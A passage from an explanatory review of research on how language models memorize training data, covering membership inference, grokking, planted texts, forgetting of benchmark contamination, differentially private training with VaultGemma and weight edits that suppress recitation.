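|D| is the size of the dataset, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and the fitted constants are c₁ = 1.34, c₂ = −0.034 and c₃ = −33.14. The F1 score measures the attack's success, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect identification. The paper prints the ratio the other way up, but with these constants only the version above falls from 1 to 0.5 as the dataset grows, as the paper says it should.

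To test the law, the researchers trained larger models on datasets chosen to give particular scores. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, the law predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, and the actual scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. A model with 124 million parameters scored only 0.66 where the law predicted 0.75, so the law is less reliable in the middle of the range.

Modern language models train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the law predicts a score of 0.5. This prediction applies to the simplest attack on an average text that appears once, so a table with thousands of copies may not be as hard to detect.

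### Memorizing first or learning first

These results might suggest that a model memorizes everything it has room for and starts to learn only when it runs out of room. This idea seems to fit grokking, in which a model gets all its training examples right long before its accuracy on new examples jumps.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) studied small models that learned division modulo a prime number. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The models trained on half of all possible problems and had to answer the rest. For the prime 113, memorizing the answers to the 6,328 training problems as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits. A model that learns the rule can answer all the problems without storing each answer.

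For each model size, Song and Ye measured how long it took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorize the same amount of random data. Small models learned the rule faster than they memorized random data, and they answered new problems as soon as they had mastered the training problems. This was true even of those with much more capacity than they needed to memorize the training data. Larger models memorized faster, and grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal. Across ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes at which grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the actual sizes were typically about a third smaller.

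A model with room to memorize a dataset may still learn the pattern first, because the order also depends on which of the two the training procedure reaches faster.

Song and Ye estimated capacity at only 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the figure from Morris and colleagues. They don't explain the gap, but their setup differed in several ways that could lower the result:

- Their measure counts one random answer per four-token sequence. The model must also use some of its capacity to tell the random questions apart, and the measure gives no credit for that. Morris and colleagues counted every token.
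- Their training included strong weight decay, which repeatedly shrinks the model's weights, and dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. Both discourage memorization.
- Their capacity tests used models with only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and stopped early when training no longer reduced the error.

The measurements can't separate these causes, but they show that "bits per parameter" depends on the training procedure and the kind of data. Neither figure therefore applies to all language models.

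### Planting texts in the training data

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, rather than on random sequences or arithmetic. They trained versions with and without planted texts, which included book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed web documents that matched the planted texts. All the copies together made up 0.08 percent of the 100-billion-token training set.

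The number of copies made a large difference to membership inference. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, these are the AUCs of the simplest attack, based on average log probability:

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
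| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This attack could detect almost nothing from a single copy, but its identification was nearly perfect with 64 copies. The web probably has more than 64 copies of at least the first rows of most of the popular tables, although they would make up a smaller share of a larger training set.

The biographies are the planted texts most like table rows. Each uses fixed sentences to give nine details about an invented person, including a birthday, an email address and a long random identifier. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always fill in a missing detail from the rest of a biography if its training data contained 16 copies of that biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name. Its success also varied between kinds of detail, so a model may memorize one value in a record and not another. On OpenML Diabetes, GPT-3.5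 could likewise fill in a missing value from the rest of the row much more often than it could write the whole row.

The models memorized the planted test questions but learned very little from them. On three of the tests, one copy of a question was enough to raise the accuracy of models trained on 100 billion tokens. But on unplanted questions from the same tests, these models were generally no better than models trained without any planted text. Their accuracy was slightly higher on one test of factual questions and in some settings of another test, and lower on WinoGrande, a test of pronouns and similar references. When Wei and colleagues planted WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form and tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, more copies led to lower accuracy.

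They suggest that a handful of examples is too few to teach a model the task. A table with thousands of similar rows gives a model far more to learn from. Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of scientific papers and did find an improvement on papers they had left out.

When biographies were repeated many times, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases of each one recalled details from a name alone better than a model trained on exact copies. A table that circulates in several formats could likewise be easier to recall in a new context. However, paraphrases did not help with test questions, so the benefit may depend on the material.

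### How models forget

In the Hubble experiments, the same number of copies led to less memorization in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in more detail in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They planted questions from seven benchmarks in the training data and held back 10,000 others for comparison. Each planted question appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times (the results give 32 instead of 36).

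Their models first trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla after the model that made it popular. Accuracy on the questions, in percent, was:

| Parameters | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42 | 48 | 57 | 81 | 96 |
| 774 million | 49 | 65 | 81 | 93 | 96 |
| 1.6 billion | 52 | 68 | 82 | 92 | 95 |

Four copies raised the largest model's accuracy by 16 points. But 12 copies no longer had a significant effect when the smallest model trained on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text.

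The reason is that the model forgets earlier training data. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies of the questions early in training and then continued with new text. After another 12.5 billion tokens, the smallest model was no more accurate on questions it had trained on 144 times than on questions it had never trained on. Some of the advantage remained when they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, which suggests that new data is important for forgetting.

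They also inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo 7B. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of this gain had disappeared.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, which makes all the weights slightly smaller at every step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the share of an update from step t₁ that directly remains at step t₂ is

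w = (1 − γλ) × (1 − γλ) × … × (1 − γλ)

with one factor for each step in between and γ usually changing over time. At a constant γ of 0.0003 and λ of 0.1, about 5 percent remains after 100,000 steps. The models forgot even faster than this. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the formula that OLMo 7B had probably forgotten what it saw in the first 40 percent of training, and Llama 3 405B what it saw in the first 10 percent. They could not test the second estimate, and an early update can also influence a model indirectly by changing how the rest of training goes.

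The two studies seem to disagree about when repetition has the most effect, perhaps because only Wei and colleagues tested questions of timing with every copy placed at the end. They found more memorization when all the copies came in the last quarter of training than when the copies were spread throughout, and none when the copies came in the first quarter. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions whose copies were spread most evenly, but they placed the copies at random and sorted the questions by average position, so their "late" questions usually had some early copies too.

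Forgetting probably reduces the effect of contamination less for popular tables than for a leaked exam, because copies of Adult Income and Kaggle Titanic are all over the web and are likely to appear throughout training. Bordt and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to random strings or other uniquely identifying information. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that a model has completely forgotten the planted questions, since it could still assign them slightly higher probabilities.

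### Models made for tables

Some models are built to predict missing values in tables. The user supplies example rows with their answers, and the model chooses an answer for a new row from those in the examples. These are not language models and can't write out a memorized row. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, tested one of them, ConTextTab, on ten tables that were not in its original training data.

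Capano and Böhler removed duplicate rows from each table, then fine-tuned the model on some of the rows and held out others, checking that the answers had similar distributions in both parts. To test a row, they made one copy of it for each possible answer and used these copies as the examples. If the possible answers are "yes" and "no", the examples contain the row once with each answer, so they don't indicate which is right. Any preference for the right answer must then come from the model itself. Capano and Böhler compared this preference with that of the original model, in case the answer was easy to guess.

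Signs of memorization appeared in eight of the ten tables, with AUCs of up to 0.67. They were most common for questions with two possible answers, but they appeared in 12 percent of runs when each training step covered 50 rows and in 1.8 percent when it covered 512. When the model trained on several tables together, with randomly chosen examples and 512 rows per step, memorization was detectable in only one table, and only after ten passes through the data. Such models normally make two to five passes.

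Capano and Böhler counted any AUC above 0.5 as detectable, which is a low standard, and tried 1,128 combinations of settings and training lengths, so some weak results probably arose by chance. The experiment is better evidence that ordinary training on many tables leaves little detectable memorization in this model than that the model memorized eight tables. It also shows how a model can predict missing values well by learning from the examples in its input, without relying much on rows stored in its weights.

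### A language model trained with differential privacy

Developers can also limit memorization from the start of training. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model. Google used the same mixture of data as for the earlier Gemma 2 models.

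The differential privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people or documents. About 20 rows of Adult Income would fit into one sequence, so a full copy of the training file would fill roughly 1,600 sequences, each covered separately.

To check for memorization, Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact matches and no near matches, defined as differing by at most 10 percent. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable share of their training data. Because Gemma 2 was trained on the same data with similar methods, filtering of the training text can't explain the difference.

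VaultGemma still learned a good deal, but its accuracy was lower than that of an ordinary model of the same size. These are its scores, in percent:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 52 | 71 | 51 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39 | 61 | 48 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46 | 49 | – |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11 | 40 | 6 |

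Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma's overall usefulness as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer training method. The gap was proportionally largest on factual questions, where VaultGemma's score was little more than a quarter of Gemma 3's. This fits Feldman's argument about rare examples, since an obscure fact may occur in only a few training sequences.

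Repeated documents get weaker protection. VaultGemma's training could include the same document up to seven times, which raises the effective ε for that document from 2 to as much as 14. A test on a million ordinary samples is also weak evidence about the few most repeated texts, which models are most likely to memorize.

### Evidence from the weights

If a model stored memorized text separately from what it had learned, one could delete the memorized text and keep the rest. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to do this with OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They looked for directions of change in the weights that mattered to few texts, rather than for individual passages.

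The method uses the curvature of the loss, the model's prediction error. Curvature is high in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes the loss rise steeply. A memorized passage has directions of high curvature, because small changes to the weights can stop the model from reciting it correctly. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts depend on still have high average curvature.

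Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix W, they collected the signals entering it and the error signals returning to it during training, and summarized each set in a matrix, A and G. They then split W into parts, each of which combines one direction vⱼ from A with one direction uᵢ from G. The curvature of a part is approximately

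Πᵢⱼ = λᵢ × μⱼ

where λᵢ and μⱼ measure the strength of the two directions. In three layers of the model, they kept the parts with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60 percent of the total, and set the others to zero.

Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9 percent of a set of passages chosen because it had memorized them. Afterwards it recited 3.4 percent. On a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell to 16 percent. An earlier method, which needs a list of passages to remove, did almost as well on the first set but left 60 percent of the quotations intact. The effect on other tasks varied:

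| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Within factual recall, accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78 percent on the names of companies' chief executives but changed little on the largest cities of countries. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

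Merullo and colleagues studied learning and memorization in the same image classifier by giving 10 percent of its training images random labels, which the model could only memorize. Before the edit, the model gave the memorized label for 82 percent of these images and the true label for 10.5 percent. After the edit, it gave the memorized label for 3.5 percent and the true label for 66.5 percent. The model had learned enough to recognize most of these images, but memorization had been overriding what it learned.

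Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, were more pessimistic about separating the two. They continued training Pythia models in two versions that differed only in whether the data included certain new texts. They then copied internal signals from the model that had memorized a text into the one that had not.

About a quarter of the memorized tokens could be explained without memory, because the model that had not trained on the texts also predicted them correctly. For the other tokens, signals copied from the model that had trained on the texts could make the second model produce the next memorized token or two, but not a longer passage. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the second model processed the signals with its own components, which had never trained on the texts. Recitation therefore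 seems to rely heavily on general language ability.

Better models memorized longer stretches of text after the same number of exposures. Models also generally memorized ordinary text better than the same tokens in random order, even though the random version was more distinctive. After a single exposure, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of an ordinary text and five of a shuffled one. If the same is true of tables, a model should need more repetitions to memorize a column of random IDs than a sentence of the same length.

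Huang and colleagues also tested three existing methods for removing memorized text. With the original prompts, two of the methods left 22 percent of passages fully extractable. When the researchers varied the prompts, by starting at a different point or replacing a word, the share rose to 56 percent. The third method was harder to get around, but often made the model produce repetitive text. The Hubble researchers tried to remove half of the texts they had planted 256 times, but every method they tried also damaged the model's memory of the other half.

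The edit by Merullo and colleagues still worked well when they varied the starting point of the prompts, but its side effects support part of Huang and colleagues' argument. The directions it removed also contributed to arithmetic and factual recall, and the edited model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose by about 20 percent on ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues also asked whether recitation in general depends on some directions more than reasoning does, whereas Huang and colleagues asked whether a particular text is stored in its own place in the model.

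A researcher can suppress recitation much more than reasoning even if the model has no separate store for each. Recitation requires dozens of correct tokens in a row, so a damaged model may fail to recite a passage but still be able to do a reasoning task. If an edit lowers the chance of each correct token from 99.9 to 90 percent, the chance of reciting 48 in a row falls from 95 percent to less than 1 percent, although the model retains most of the information.

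A drop in recitation therefore doesn't show that the memorized information is gone. A stricter test would compare the probabilities the edited model gives to the passages with those given by a model that never trained on them. If the edited model still needed fewer bits to encode them, some of the memorized information would remain.
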